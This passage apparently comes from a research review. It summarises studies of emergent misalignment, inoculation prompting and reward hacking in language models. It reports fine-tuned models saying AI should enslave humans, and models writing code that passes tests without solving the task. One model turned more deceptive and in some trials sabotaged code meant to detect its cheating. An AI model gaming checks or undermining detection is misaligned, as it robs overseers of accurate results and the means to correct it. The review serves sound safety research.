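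Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this broad change emergent misalignment.

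A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, as well as the flawed code. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. With the original requests, models trained on 500 distinct examples became much less misaligned than models trained on 6,000.

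Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with different flaws and models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters.

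Flawed examples in mixed-quality data can make a model broadly misaligned if there are enough of them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on correct and incorrect answers mixed in different proportions. The share of incorrect answers needed to produce broad misalignment ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. They traced much of this misalignment to a pattern of activity inside the model that also appears when it processes ordinary text featuring morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good answers largely reversed it. These experiments used deliberately flawed answers about a single subject, so the threshold could be quite different for a log with many unrelated mistakes.

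Inoculation prompting, which means naming the flaw in the training prompt, can limit the spread. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, and added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. When they removed this instruction after training, the model still wrote in capitals but mostly in English. On the insecure code data, a training prompt that described the assistant as malicious reduced misalignment in answers to ordinary questions.

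They suggest that the prompt makes the flaw less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. For a single choice between answers, training pushes up the recorded answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that answer. If the model would give a flawed answer 1% of the time, this factor is 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 60%, the factor falls to 0.40, and much of what the model learns can depend on the prompt being present.

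Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, the training data contained programs written to pass particular tests without solving the problem. Asking for such programs in the training prompts reduced how often the model wrote them later, and the model still learned to write working code. Prompts that drew out the flaw more strongly before training generally reduced it more afterwards.

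The method also worked when a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks with automatic checks that it could trick. As it learned to cheat, it became more deceptive elsewhere, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on almost every task.

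An inoculation prompt resembles the quality labels given to π0.7, because both describe the kind of recording the model is learning from. When the models are used, π0.7 receives a label for good behaviour, while the inoculated model receives no prompt about the flaw. Prompting for the flaw later can still bring it out. Whoever writes the training prompt also has to know what the flaw is, which for an uncurated log means examining the data first.
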